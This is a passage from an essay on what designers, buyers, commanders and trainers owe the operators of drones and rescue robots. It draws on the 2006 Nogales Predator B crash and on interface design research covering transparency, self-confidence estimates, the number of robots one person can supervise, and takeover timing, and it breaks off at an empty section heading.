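Operators need more than awareness to recover. In Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, the pilots had enough information to save the aircraft but were poorly equipped to use it. One pushed his controls forward while the other pulled back, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The two junior pilots also had little experience with less automated aircraft. A duty to help operators recover must therefore also cover working controls and practice.

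Designers and commanders don't control everything that affects operators' awareness, since hills and enemy jammers can also cut communication links. They can't owe operators a link that never fails, but they can plan for outages.

In Goodin's terms, designers are responsible for a result. He thinks this involves making sure something is in place to produce the result, checking from time to time that it still works, and changing it if it doesn't. A manufacturer that adds a tilt gauge has not met this responsibility until it has checked that operators notice the gauge.

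### A lost-link accident

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone patrolling the US border crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. US Customs and Border Protection owned the drone, and its manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it under contract. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes the crash.

The control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Each had a lever whose middle position cut off the engine's fuel if that console was flying the aircraft, but locked the camera's iris if it was operating the camera. The camera operator's lever was therefore normally left in the middle. When the pilot's console froze, he switched control to the camera console without using the checklist, and did not first move its lever forward as the checklist required. The switch cut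 off the fuel and stopped the engine.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. His main display showed no engine data, the warnings on another screen were not in order of priority, and the same tone sounded for every fault. He sent the aircraft onto its lost-link route, a preset path for a drone that has lost contact. Without power, the aircraft sank until the ground station could no longer reach it by radio. To save its battery, it had also switched off its satellite link, which the automatic engine restart needed.

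The Board found that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he could diagnose the problem quickly. But it gave the probable cause as his failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been there. It listed the repeated console freezes, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and the agency's weak oversight as contributing factors. An early FlightGlobal report, based on the Board's preliminary information, began "Operator error caused the 25 April crash".

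In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues list 16 failures and attribute ten to General Atomics, five to the border agency and one to a defence contracts agency. Only two of the 16 were things the pilot did when he switched consoles.

Their findings and the Board's suggest a division of duties by role:

| Role | What they owe | What went wrong at Nogales |
|---|---|---|
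| Designer | Controls that tolerate an ordinary slip, and displays that show what has failed | The lever had two functions, and the automatic restart needed a link that shut down when the engine did |
| Buyer | Testing, spare parts and repair of known faults | The station's log recorded 16 freezes in five months, and the agency had no immediate plan to fix them |
| Commander, or whoever authorises the mission | A crew able to cope, and a safe plan for a lost link | An official let a partly trained pilot fly if an instructor was present, but nobody made sure he was |
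| Trainer | Practice in recovering from failures | The pilot had missed 5 of 32 required training events, and had no simulator for practising emergencies |
| Operator | Use of the means provided, and a warning when they are inadequate | The pilot skipped the checklist |

Goodin would assign tasks largely according to who is able to do them. Only the designer could give the fuel and the iris separate levers, and only the crew could run through the checklist that night. One organisation may have several roles. General Atomics built the drone and trained and employed its pilot, so the pilot's mistake didn't release it from the designer's duties.

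Some duties back up others. Goodin's example is godparents, who step in when parents fail. Similarly, a buyer that knows of a recurring fault should insist on a repair or stop flying. There had also been an earlier warning about the lever. In July 2004, the engine of a similar Coast Guard drone shut down after its crew switched consoles, though the crew restarted it.

Blaming the designer doesn't excuse the pilot. Goodin points out that shares of responsibility need not add up to one, since nine people who commit a murder together can each be fully responsible for it. At Nogales, neither the skipped checklist nor the lever's two functions would have done any harm without the other. Who should pay for the wreck is a separate question, because its owner can claim the cost only once.

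People also deserve less blame if they had good reason to be unsure whether a job was theirs. Carrigan and colleagues found confusion over which representative could approve a pilot, the border agency's or the defence agency's. Whoever authorises a mission should settle such questions before it starts.

### Did the operator accept the risk?

A bomb-disposal technician who volunteers for the work knows that robots break down. Goodin would say this makes no difference, because he thinks it doesn't matter how someone became vulnerable, even if it was through their own choices. Rogers and colleagues disagree. They follow the philosopher Eva Kittay in arguing that the history of a relationship often helps determine who should respond to a person's vulnerability, and how.

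Volunteering weakens an operator's claim in one way, but the claim is also strengthened because designers and commanders helped to create the operator's dependence. Volunteers can accept only the risks they know about. The Nogales pilot had done most of his flying on an earlier Predator, on which the levers did not have to match before a switch. He may have accepted the risk of engine failure, but probably not the risk that a camera setting could stop the engine. A manufacturer that uses operators' consent as a defence therefore has to tell them about a robot's weaknesses. It cannot use that defence for conscripts, who had no choice.

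### Is an imperfect robot better than sending a person?

Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) report in *What, Why and When* that armies are turning to robots partly to keep troops out of danger, although the AI was still so brittle that people remained the main operators. Requiring an excellent display before anyone uses a robot could therefore lead to deaths.

Suppose a team deals with 100 bombs a month. Walking up to a bomb kills a technician 1 time in 100, using a robot with a poor display leads to a death 1 time in 500, and using one with a good display 1 time in 1,000. If the team works by hand for six months while it waits for the good display, it can expect six deaths, instead of 1.2 with the poor display. The good display then saves one more life every ten months than the poor one would, so it would take four years to make up for the delay.

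With these invented numbers, the team should start using the poor robot immediately, but the designer can still improve its display while it is in use. The comparison with sending a person shows that a robot is worth having, but the designer may still owe its operator more.

Haste also creates risks. The Safety Board noted that the border agency was under orders to start flying Predators within a very short time, and that it depended heavily on contractors for safety when the drone crashed.

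### Should designers remove the dependence instead?

The Nogales pilot might have been helped most by a drone whose safety didn't depend on his noticing a problem. The Board recommended a way to restart the engine, perhaps automatically, without the direct radio link. Carrigan and colleagues suggested a lockout that would prevent switching between consoles if the lever positions didn't match. Either would probably have been better than a clearer warning, which helps only if someone sees it in time.

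So designers should remove a dependence when they can do so reliably, and where dependence remains, they owe the operator awareness. Removing it reliably is difficult. The Predator already had an automatic restart and a lost-link route, but Carrigan and colleagues think these backups gave the operators a false sense of security. The operators believed the drone was circling at a steady height while it was sinking.

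Rogers and colleagues use the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for several kinds of harm, including cases where an attempt to protect people makes them more vulnerable. They were writing about social policy, but an untested backup can have the same effect. Designers who say they have removed a dependence should show that the backup works in the conditions that would trigger it. At Nogales, that would have meant testing the restart with the engine off and the drone on battery power.

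Rogers and colleagues also criticise Goodin for focusing on protecting people and neglecting their ability to act for themselves. This criticism gives designers a reason not to automate everything and then leave operators answerable for the outcome. Awareness and working controls make operators less vulnerable by letting them act for themselves.

### People who never chose the robot

The Nogales pilot was in no physical danger, but the people living near the crash site were, and they had no say in the flight. The Board found that the planners of the lost-link routes had not thought enough about keeping the drone away from populated areas. If nobody restored the link, the drone would keep flying its route until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along it. The Board wanted future routes to end in a safe crash zone.

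A casualty on an evacuation robot is even more vulnerable, since they may be unconscious when someone loads them onto it. Goodin's principle covers them even though nobody depends on them in return, and the operator has part of the obligation to them. Designers and commanders therefore owe the operator awareness partly so that the operator can meet that obligation.

These claims can also conflict. The casualty needs to get out alive, and it makes no difference to them whether their rescuer understands the robot. If a self-driving robot were more likely to get them out than a well-informed operator, the casualty's claim would favour the robot.

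### What the rules require

The closest US military rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. It requires the human-machine interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to:

- "be readily understandable to trained operators", for example by clearly showing which actions they must perform and which the system will perform
- "provide transparent feedback on system status"
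- "provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions"

The January 2023 text was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive divides responsibility much as the Nogales table does. The military departments must design understandable interfaces, certify that operators have had training and review that training periodically. Commanders must use each system in line with its design, testing and operator training. Operators must use the weapons with appropriate care.

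The stated purpose of the interface rules is to help operators make good decisions about engaging targets. The directive defines failure broadly, including jamming, poor communications and faulty interaction between people and machines. But it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, not as protecting the operator or recovering the machine.

It also excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover a bomb-disposal robot like Rivero's or one that evacuates casualties. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA or border control agencies. A manufacturer has to follow it only if the department writes its requirements into a contract.

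NASA comes closer to stating the duty directly. Volume 2 of its *Space Flight Human-System Standard*, first issued in 2011 and revised several times since, requires systems to give crew members the situation awareness they need for their tasks, and a way to regain it if they lose it. The standard binds NASA's crewed spaceflight programmes and contractors whose contracts include it. The requirement would help an astronaut working a robotic arm, but it wasn't written for engineers who direct a Mars rover from Earth.

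Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override it and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

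Unlike the Pentagon's directive and NASA's standard, the Act is binding law for private companies. But it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed their start from August 2026.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Which robots it leaves out | Status in December 2026 |
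|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The US Defense Department | Unarmed ones | No newer version than January 2023, as of March 2026 |
| NASA's human-system standard | NASA's crewed programmes, and contractors through their contracts | Those on missions without a crew | In use |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU | Exclusively military ones, and any that are not high-risk | Applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products |

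Many of the robots people depend on most fall outside these rules. The Nogales drone was unarmed and belonged to a border agency, so Directive 3000.09 would not cover it even today. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include rescue robots, and a robot driven entirely by hand, like the one at the German chemical plant, may contain no AI for the Act to regulate. General product-safety and workplace laws may still apply, but they weren't written with operators' awareness in mind. A fire brigade or army buying an unarmed robot can fill part of the gap by putting the directive's three interface requirements into the purchase contract.

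## What the robot must tell its operator and let the operator change

A purchase contract that requires "transparent feedback on system status" leaves an engineer to decide what to show on the operator's screen. Johnson and colleagues proposed a way to decide this in their 2014 article defining interdependence. They first identify how an operator and a robot could help each other, then ask what each would need to see, predict and change for that help to work.

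### Observability, predictability and directability

Observability means the operator can see what matters about the robot's state and findings. Predictability means the operator can anticipate the robot's actions well enough to rely on them when planning. Directability means the operator can change what the robot does by giving it an order, a suggestion or a relevant fact.

Johnson and colleagues use a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen to illustrate what goes wrong when operators can't see, predict or change what a robot does. In the study, a science team worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists couldn't watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to work out what had caused a problem. They had trouble understanding some of the robot's decisions, which would also have made its next decision hard to anticipate. The robot could take some actions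 that the scientists could not, and they had no way to step in.

An operator can have any of the three without the others. A robot wedged under a beam may send a clear picture of the beam but give the operator no control over the joint that would free the robot. Another may obey every command promptly without warning that it is about to tip over.

The robot needs the same things from its operator. If it asks whether to cross a gap and gets no reply, its software should distinguish an operator who is still thinking from a dropped link, because the robot should wait for the operator but may have to turn back if the link is down.

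Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide enough of each of the three to support the kinds of help they have chosen, but not to maximise any of them. They warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

### Working out the requirements for a mission

The coactive design method has three stages. Designers identify where the operator and the robot could help each other, build mechanisms that make the help possible, and then check how each new mechanism has affected the rest of the system. They usually have to go through these stages more than once.

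In the first stage, they break the task into steps and list the knowledge, skills and abilities that each step requires. They then consider different ways to divide the roles, with one party doing the step and the other supporting it, and give each party a colour:

| Colour | Party doing the step | Party supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not always reliably | Could make it more reliable |
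| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help if the step is to succeed |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

The two colours together show what to build. If both the robot and the operator are yellow, the operator's help is optional but worth supporting. If both are orange, the mission depends on that help. If the robot is yellow and the operator is red, nobody can make up for the robot's errors, so the engineers have to improve the robot.

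Fong's 2001 robot, which asked its operator whether an obstacle was passable, shows how the ratings turn into requirements. The operator can help only if they can see the obstacle, the robot asks before it goes on, and the answer changes what the robot does. Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

Now take a fire brigade that wants a tracked robot with an arm to cross rubble and inspect a room behind a closed door, over a link with a half-second delay. With invented ratings, the table might look like this:

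| Step | Robot | Operator's support | What the operator must see | What the operator must foresee | What the operator must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its balance on loose rubble | Yellow | Red: the delay is too long | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
| Choose a route | Yellow: misjudges loose slopes | Yellow | The slope and the robot's tilt | The planned route, before the robot moves | The waypoints |
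| Judge whether it can cross a gap | Yellow | Yellow | The gap and its width | That the robot will stop and ask | The robot's decision |
| Open the door | Orange: can turn a handle but not find it | Orange | The gripper and the handle from the side | Where the arm will move | The handle's position on the robot's map |
| Search the room | Yellow: misses people under debris | Yellow | The pictures, and which areas no camera has covered | Where the robot will look next | Where it looks |
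| Return if the link drops | Yellow | Red once the link is down | The last confirmed position | When it will turn back, and by which route | Both of these, before it goes in |

The table is useful partly because it leaves out information the operator can't act on. For example, the screen needn't show the force on each track, because the operator can't help the robot balance. The table also includes items that a designer might forget, such as the areas that no camera has covered. Without this information, an operator who sees twenty clear pictures of a room may assume that they show all of it.

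In the last row, the operator can help only before the link fails, so the screen must offer the choice of return routes before then.

This table covers only one division of roles. If the operator steers by hand instead, the robot takes the supporting role and could warn about a slope that looks flat on camera. Johnson and colleagues often recommend designing for both arrangements when neither party is fully reliable, so that one party can try after the other has failed.

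### A script that nobody could correct

Johnson and colleagues used coactive design in DARPA's 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, where they competed as part of a team from IHMC, a research institute in Florida. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified to operate a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas. It had to walk over mud, hills and debris, drive a car, and attach a hose to a spigot and turn on a valve. Each team had five half-hour attempts at each task and controlled the robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second.

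The operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team didn't write software to do it. Instead, the operator dragged a virtual hose over the real one in the sensor data, which gave the robot the hose's position. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid out of line with the real one, and the operator could see the error and drag the virtual hose back. Operators made 34 such corrections during the hose runs.

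To move the robot's arm, the operator first placed a virtual arm, which turned green if the real arm could reach that position and red if it couldn't. John Carff, the robot's main operator, explains in *IHMC's 'Running Man' is second best in robotics competition* that he could preview the arm's path and check that it wouldn't hit anything before approving it. In the hose runs, the operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands and had to move individual joints for the other 1%. Without that second option, the team would have failed three of its five runs.

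The team's attempts to automate grasping and lifting the hose show what each requirement contributes. They first recorded a successful attempt as a script and played it back. The robot couldn't check whether its hand had closed on the hose, and the script gave the operator no chance to check either, so the script failed repeatedly. Next, they had the script stop at each step and display the upcoming action. The operator could now see a bad grasp coming, but could only abort and record a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

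Over the five hose runs, the operators used about 50 scripts and intervened in half of them. Eight scripts failed anyway, but the operators recovered from all eight failures. This ability to recover was crucial, because each run needed about ten scripts. If any failure had ended the run, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of finishing would have been:

0.84¹⁰ ≈ 17%

The true figure without operators would probably have been lower still, because the 84% success rate already includes the benefit of their corrections.

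### What the scores can't show

IHMC won with 52 points out of 60. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39, although both teams' robots fell 12 times. Johnson and colleagues attribute their score to the system's ability to recover from trouble. In one driving run, the car left the road and the jolt moved the robot out of position, so the automatic method of selecting reverse gear failed. The operator could see why and selected reverse another way.

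IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) gives the scores for each run. The team scored all 20 points for walking and 19 for the hose, but only 13 for driving. The robot had trouble with the car in two driving runs, which accounted for six of the eight points lost.

At the Trials in late 2013, the team used a real Atlas for eight tasks, including clearing debris, opening doors and climbing a ladder. The organisers alternated the link between 1 megabit per second with a 0.1-second delay and 100 kilobits per second with a 1-second delay. IHMC came second of 16 teams.

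The real robot brought new problems with observability. Its laser scanner reported false points behind the edges of objects, which made it hard to judge how thick a valve was. Its arm sensors were also slightly off, so the arm on the screen didn't match the real one. An operator could line up the robot's hand perfectly on the screen and still miss the object. The team had to calibrate the arm by filming a target fixed to the end of it, because changing the display could not correct wrong joint angles.

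We can't tell from these results how much coactive design contributed, because no team entered the same robot with and without it. IHMC's preparation may have mattered just as much. Before operating the robot, people had to show they could reliably get full marks on a practice task, and had to do so again whenever the software changed. Each operator worked in only one event, so that they could concentrate on a single run. IHMC credits its perfect walking scores to its walking software, many hours of practice and a display that marked risky footsteps.

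TRACLabs, another team that tried to keep the operator in the loop as much as possible, came fourth in the virtual contest and sixth at the Trials. Involving the operator doesn't guarantee a win, although TRACLabs might have done worse without it. Comparing the three versions of the hose script is fairer, because the same team tried each on the same job, but Johnson and colleagues give failure counts only for the last version.

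### Showing the robot's reasoning

Coactive design identifies the steps at which an operator needs information. How much of the robot's decision-making to show is the subject of the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, describe its three levels, which support Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. For a scout robot, they might look like this:

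| Level | What the robot conveys | Example on the operator's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current goals and actions | Going to the north room by the left-hand route |
| 2 | Its reasoning | The right-hand route is shorter but too steep |
| 3 | Its predictions and their uncertainty | Arrival in six minutes; depth of one gap unknown |

The levels cover observability and predictability but not directability. An operator may understand why a robot is taking a bad route and still be unable to change it.

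In 2018, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* extended the original model to make transparency run both ways, so that it also covers what the robot needs from the operator. For example, an operator who hears over the radio that a floor is about to collapse needs a way to tell the robot, because its route may otherwise look sensible.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* describes an experiment from the mid-2010s that tested these levels of transparency. A software agent helped participants manage several uncrewed vehicles by recommending a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Participants did eight missions at each of three levels. In three of every eight, the agent was wrong because it lacked outside information such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

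Someone who always followed the agent would have been right five times out of eight, so using it correctly meant recognising when to reject its advice. As transparency increased, participants performed better, trusted the agent more and found it easier to use. Their workload and response times did not increase.

Two studies in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) also found that transparency could improve performance without adding to workload. Trust rose with transparency, but adding uncertainty to the display did not raise it further. Showing uncertainty may still be useful. If a display shows that a gap's depth is unknown, the operator ought to be more cautious about that gap, even if they also think better of the display.

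Choosing between plans is also calmer work than getting a robot out of rubble. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) observed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of safety-critical work, that nobody had yet systematically documented the experimental support for transparency. A designer shouldn't assume an explanation that helps someone compare two plans will also help someone whose robot is sliding downhill.

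### A robot's estimate of its own chances

The third level of the SAT model requires the robot to predict how well it will do. Researchers call this self-assessment and use the term "machine self-confidence" for a machine's estimate of its ability to complete a task.

One way to make such an estimate is to simulate the task many times before starting, while varying whatever the robot is unsure of, such as the slope and the grip of its tracks. If the robot gets across the rubble in 820 of 1,000 simulations, it can report an 82% chance of success. The limited number of simulations adds a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points either way:

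1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000) ≈ 0.024

More simulations would reduce this margin, but they wouldn't correct a simulator that treats wet clay as dry gravel.

The robot can update its estimate on the way by comparing its progress with its predictions. If its tracks have turned far enough to carry it two metres but it has moved only half a metre, it is probably slipping. After each step, it can test the result, for example by checking whether its gripper is holding anything.

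The simulated Atlas couldn't check its grasp on the hose, and its hand hid the hose from its camera. Operators had to check the grasp using a three-dimensional model that they could view from any angle. The software did assess some of its plans in advance. It coloured planned footsteps according to how dangerous they seemed, and turned the virtual arm red when the robot's arm couldn't reach. These warnings were narrower than an estimated chance of completing the mission, such as 82%, but probably more useful, because they showed the operator which footstep or arm position to change.

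IHMC concluded in its 2017 report that robots were not yet ready for disaster work, partly because they couldn't recognise problems and react to them. Researchers have since worked on this, including in the 2026 experiment on when a Spot robot should ask for help.

The main danger is that the robot's estimate will be wrong just when the operator most needs it. Imagine a robot that reports a 95% chance of success for every crossing. It is right about gravel, but its software can't tell wet clay from gravel, and on clay its true chance is only 30%. Over 100 crossings, the results would be:

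| Ground | Crossings | Robot's estimate | True chance of success | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 90 | 95% | 95% | 4.5 |
| Clay | 10 | 95% | 30% | 7 |

About 61% of the robot's failures happen on the clay, where its reassuring estimate gives the operator the least reason to watch. A buyer who only compares the robot's overall success rate of 88.5% with its average estimate of 95% might miss this and consider it only slightly overconfident.

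Errors like this are likely because the robot often uses the same sensors and software to act and to assess itself. On the real Atlas, for example, a faulty reading from an arm joint could have both put the hand in the wrong place and turned the virtual arm green.

An independent check would help, such as monitoring motor current, which may be unusually high on soft ground that the camera has missed. The screen could also show what the estimate is based on, such as 200 earlier crossings of gravel and none of clay. An operator who can see clay would then know to disregard the 95%.

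### Does more information overload the operator?

If all of this is on one screen, an operator who is reading why the robot chose the left-hand route may not notice that the robot is tipping over. Senaratne and colleagues interviewed 16 people with repeated experience of working in teams with robots, and they reject the common assumption that operators should know everything at all times. They count excess awareness as a problem, along with awareness that is lost, late, inaccurate or incomplete. These problems can lead to missed, delayed and unnecessary actions, as well as overload.

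They also point out that most attempts to improve awareness give the operator more information or more ways to receive it, which tends to increase cognitive load. Workload stayed steady in the transparency experiments, but that only partly answers this concern, because those participants were not driving a robot over rubble while a commander called them on the radio.

What the robot tells its operator should depend on the task and the moment. When a capable robot is crossing easy ground, its operator may need to know very little. At a gap, the operator needs to see the gap and its width but probably doesn't need to know how the robot chose its route. According to Senaratne and colleagues, Chen's team noted in 2014 that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome.

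Because bandwidth was limited in the virtual contest, the IHMC team designed their interface to show only what the operator needed. They found that this let the operator control the robot efficiently even though it had little autonomy.

A robot can save a lot of time by being selective about when it questions its operator. If it meets 40 gaps in a 30-minute mission and each question takes the operator 20 seconds, asking about every gap would take up 44% of the mission. If it asks only when it estimates its chance of success at below 80%, and ten gaps fall below that threshold, the questions take up 11%.

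But the robot's estimate then also determines what the operator sees. The robot that mistakes clay for gravel would never ask about clay. Designers can reduce this risk by making the robot ask about any gap deep enough to trap it, however high its estimate. They should also let operators view hidden information at any time, because an operator may be worried for reasons the software can't detect.

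### Designs from 2025 and 2026

One recent design gives the operator less to do without showing them less. Aldridge, Errico and colleagues tested it with 22 people at the US Military Academy at West Point and presented the results in 2025 in *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*. Participants moved four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation, stopping at three lines on a map to report by radio.

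In one condition, they placed a waypoint for each robot at every line. In the other, they used a toolset called PETAAR with ATAK, a map application that military units already use in the field. They placed one waypoint per line for the whole team, and the robots kept the formation themselves. Every 30 seconds, participants had to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the robots could crash into each other. The average results were:

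| Measure | One waypoint per robot | One waypoint for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Formation score, out of 12 | 9.45 | 12 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Time to reach the last line | 4 min 3 s | 4 min 19 s |

The differences in awareness and formation were statistically significant, but those in workload and time were not. The perfect formation score was inevitable because the software kept the robots in place.

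Participants probably answered more questions correctly because they had more attention to spare when they placed three waypoints instead of twelve. Marking all three lines on the map before the robots set off may also have helped them understand the plan. They watched the robots move on the same display in both conditions, so a better picture of the movement can't explain the difference.

A single command for four robots is convenient as long as all four work. The field was flat, the route was straight and no robot broke down. If one had thrown a track, the operator would have needed to direct it separately, much as the Atlas operators occasionally needed to move a single joint. A deployed version should therefore keep individual control available, even if operators rarely use it.

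Fourteen of the 22 participants were cadets or other Army personnel, so many of them could plausibly use such a system one day, but Aldridge and colleagues tested it only in simulation. They describe the work as a pilot study and had originally calculated that they would need 36 participants.

None of the other recent studies is a field test with a working crew either. Senaratne and colleagues interviewed people with plenty of practical experience, but produced a framework rather than an interface. In 2024, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested four levels of transparency in a ship's automatic collision-avoidance system with 34 nautical navigators. They were the right kind of user, but they were interpreting 16 prepared traffic situations. The best evidence from real robots is older, and comes from the 2013 Trials and from Robinson and colleagues' 2022 search missions with two expert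 operators.

Buyers can do some testing themselves. In their thesis, *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication*, US Marine officers Fout and Ploski (2018) argue that a robot joining a Marine unit should have to meet set standards, as every Marine does. They propose ways to measure whether the robot's interface provides observability, predictability and directability.

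A fire brigade could interrupt a practice mission with the rubble-crossing robot at ten unannounced moments and ask the operator where the robot is, what it will do next and how to stop it. The contract might require the operator to answer all three questions correctly at nine of the ten moments. At some of the ten, the robot should be stuck or its estimate of its chances of success should be wrong, because a test in which everything works can't show whether the operator would notice a failure.

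## Attention, warning and takeover when a robot fails

An operator who knows where a robot is and how to stop it may still act too late to save it. They may be busy with another robot when it fails, or need half a minute to understand a problem that will wreck the robot in ten seconds.

### How many robots one person can look after

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long an operator must attend to it to restore acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich illustrated neglect time in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) with a simple robot that drives in whatever direction its user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is the time it takes to reach the next obstacle or turning, so it is shorter in a dense wood than in a field.

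While one robot works alone, the operator can help others. This gives an estimate of how many robots one person can handle, which researchers call fan-out:

robots = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each robot runs for 9 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one operator can handle four robots, because there is time to help the other three before the first needs help again. A robot that someone drives by hand has a neglect time, the time it can run unattended, close to zero, so an operator can handle only one. Olsen and Goodrich warn against judging a robot by its neglect time alone, because making it drive more slowly lengthens that time without making it any more capable.

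Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting. It may wait because the operator is helping another vehicle, or because the operator hasn't realised that it needs help:

robots = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

They count the time an operator takes to get their bearings, after turning to a vehicle, as part of interaction time. An extra minute to regain awareness therefore has the same effect on the answer whether the operator spends it noticing the problem or understanding it:

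| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Time to regain awareness | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator always knows what is happening | 9 min | 3 min | 0 min | 4 |
| The operator has to regain awareness | 9 min | 3 min | 1 min | 3.25 |
| Failures also cut neglect time | 4 min | 3 min | 1 min | 2 |

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, but an average of 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Including waiting time reduced the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was smallest with the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

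Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The researchers also counted an operator as unaware whenever a problem went unattended and the operator was doing nothing else. This would include someone who had noticed the problem and was thinking about it, so the figure of 264 seconds may be too high.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the basic formula is also too optimistic because neglect time doesn't distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The study measured the two separately and found that both of the most common models overestimated how many robots people could handle. Suppose a robot can run alone for 9 minutes, but its operator doesn't trust it and checks it after 4. If each interaction takes 3 minutes, that operator can manage only 2.3 robots. An operator who thinks the same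 robot can run for 15 minutes may leave it stuck for 6.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reaches the opposite conclusion. Its mathematical analysis and simulations put the largest manageable team at or above the formula's estimate, depending on how much the times vary and which robot the operator helps first. The simulated robots were surveying an area, so waiting for help probably did little harm beyond the lost time, but it could do much more if a robot were carrying a casualty.

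### Several failures at once

At the example's limit of four robots, the operator has no time to spare, because each robot needs 3 minutes of the 12-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within 70% allows at most 8.4 minutes of interaction per cycle, enough for two robots but not three.

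The formula also relies on averages and assumes that robots fail independently. If a jammer stops all four at once, and each takes 3 minutes to recover, the last one waits 9 minutes before the operator turns to it. The crew therefore needs a rule for which robot to recover first, and the operator's screen should show which one needs help most urgently.

Robots could also ask for help more selectively. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes robots that either join a queue for the operator or carry on without help, taking into account the consequences of failing alone. This shortens the queue, but a robot that mistakes wet clay for gravel will carry on when it should wait.

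Some operators handle far more than four robots. *GURU* (2026) describes DARPA field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, although measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains how one person can supervise so many. The operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when they work independently, but more slowly when a single command can direct many of them.

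A stuck robot usually still needs individual attention. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) reports on software that helped one person supervise a team of robots. The software's task list grew with every robot added, and became inefficient when the supervisor had to postpone tasks and do them out of order.

### One takeover, step by step

A takeover is the operator's assumption of a task that the robot was doing. Suppose a scout robot is driving itself across a sloping floor when its tracks lose their grip. It starts to slide at 0.2 metres a second towards a stairwell 6 metres away, while its operator is talking on the radio. With invented times, the takeover might go like this:

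| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The robot's software finds that its movement doesn't match the turning of its tracks | 3 s |
| Warning | A beep sounds and a voice gives the reason | 5 s |
| Reorientation | The operator leaves the radio, finds the right camera and works out which way the robot is facing | 12 s |
| Decision | The operator chooses between reversing and bracing the robot with its arm | 4 s |
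| Action | The operator takes the controls, the command crosses the link and the robot stops | 5 s |

The takeover needs 29 seconds. The failure allows 30:

time allowed = distance to the danger / speed = 6 / 0.2 = 30 seconds

If the operator spends two more seconds on the radio, the robot falls. If the slide starts only 4 metres from the stairwell, the robot falls after 20 seconds, before the operator can save it.

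Designers can shorten the takeover, for example by bringing up the right camera view automatically, or they can give the operator more time. Detecting the slope two metres earlier would add ten seconds in this example. A robot that can stop safely as soon as it detects a problem may give its operator as long as they need. Stopping doesn't work if the robot is sliding, under fire or carrying a badly wounded person.

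Operators in a hurry may also act before they understand the problem. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that becomes unstable in strong winds at high altitude. An operator who sees only a mountain on the camera might climb to avoid it, when the drone needs to descend out of the wind.

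### What takeover experiments have measured

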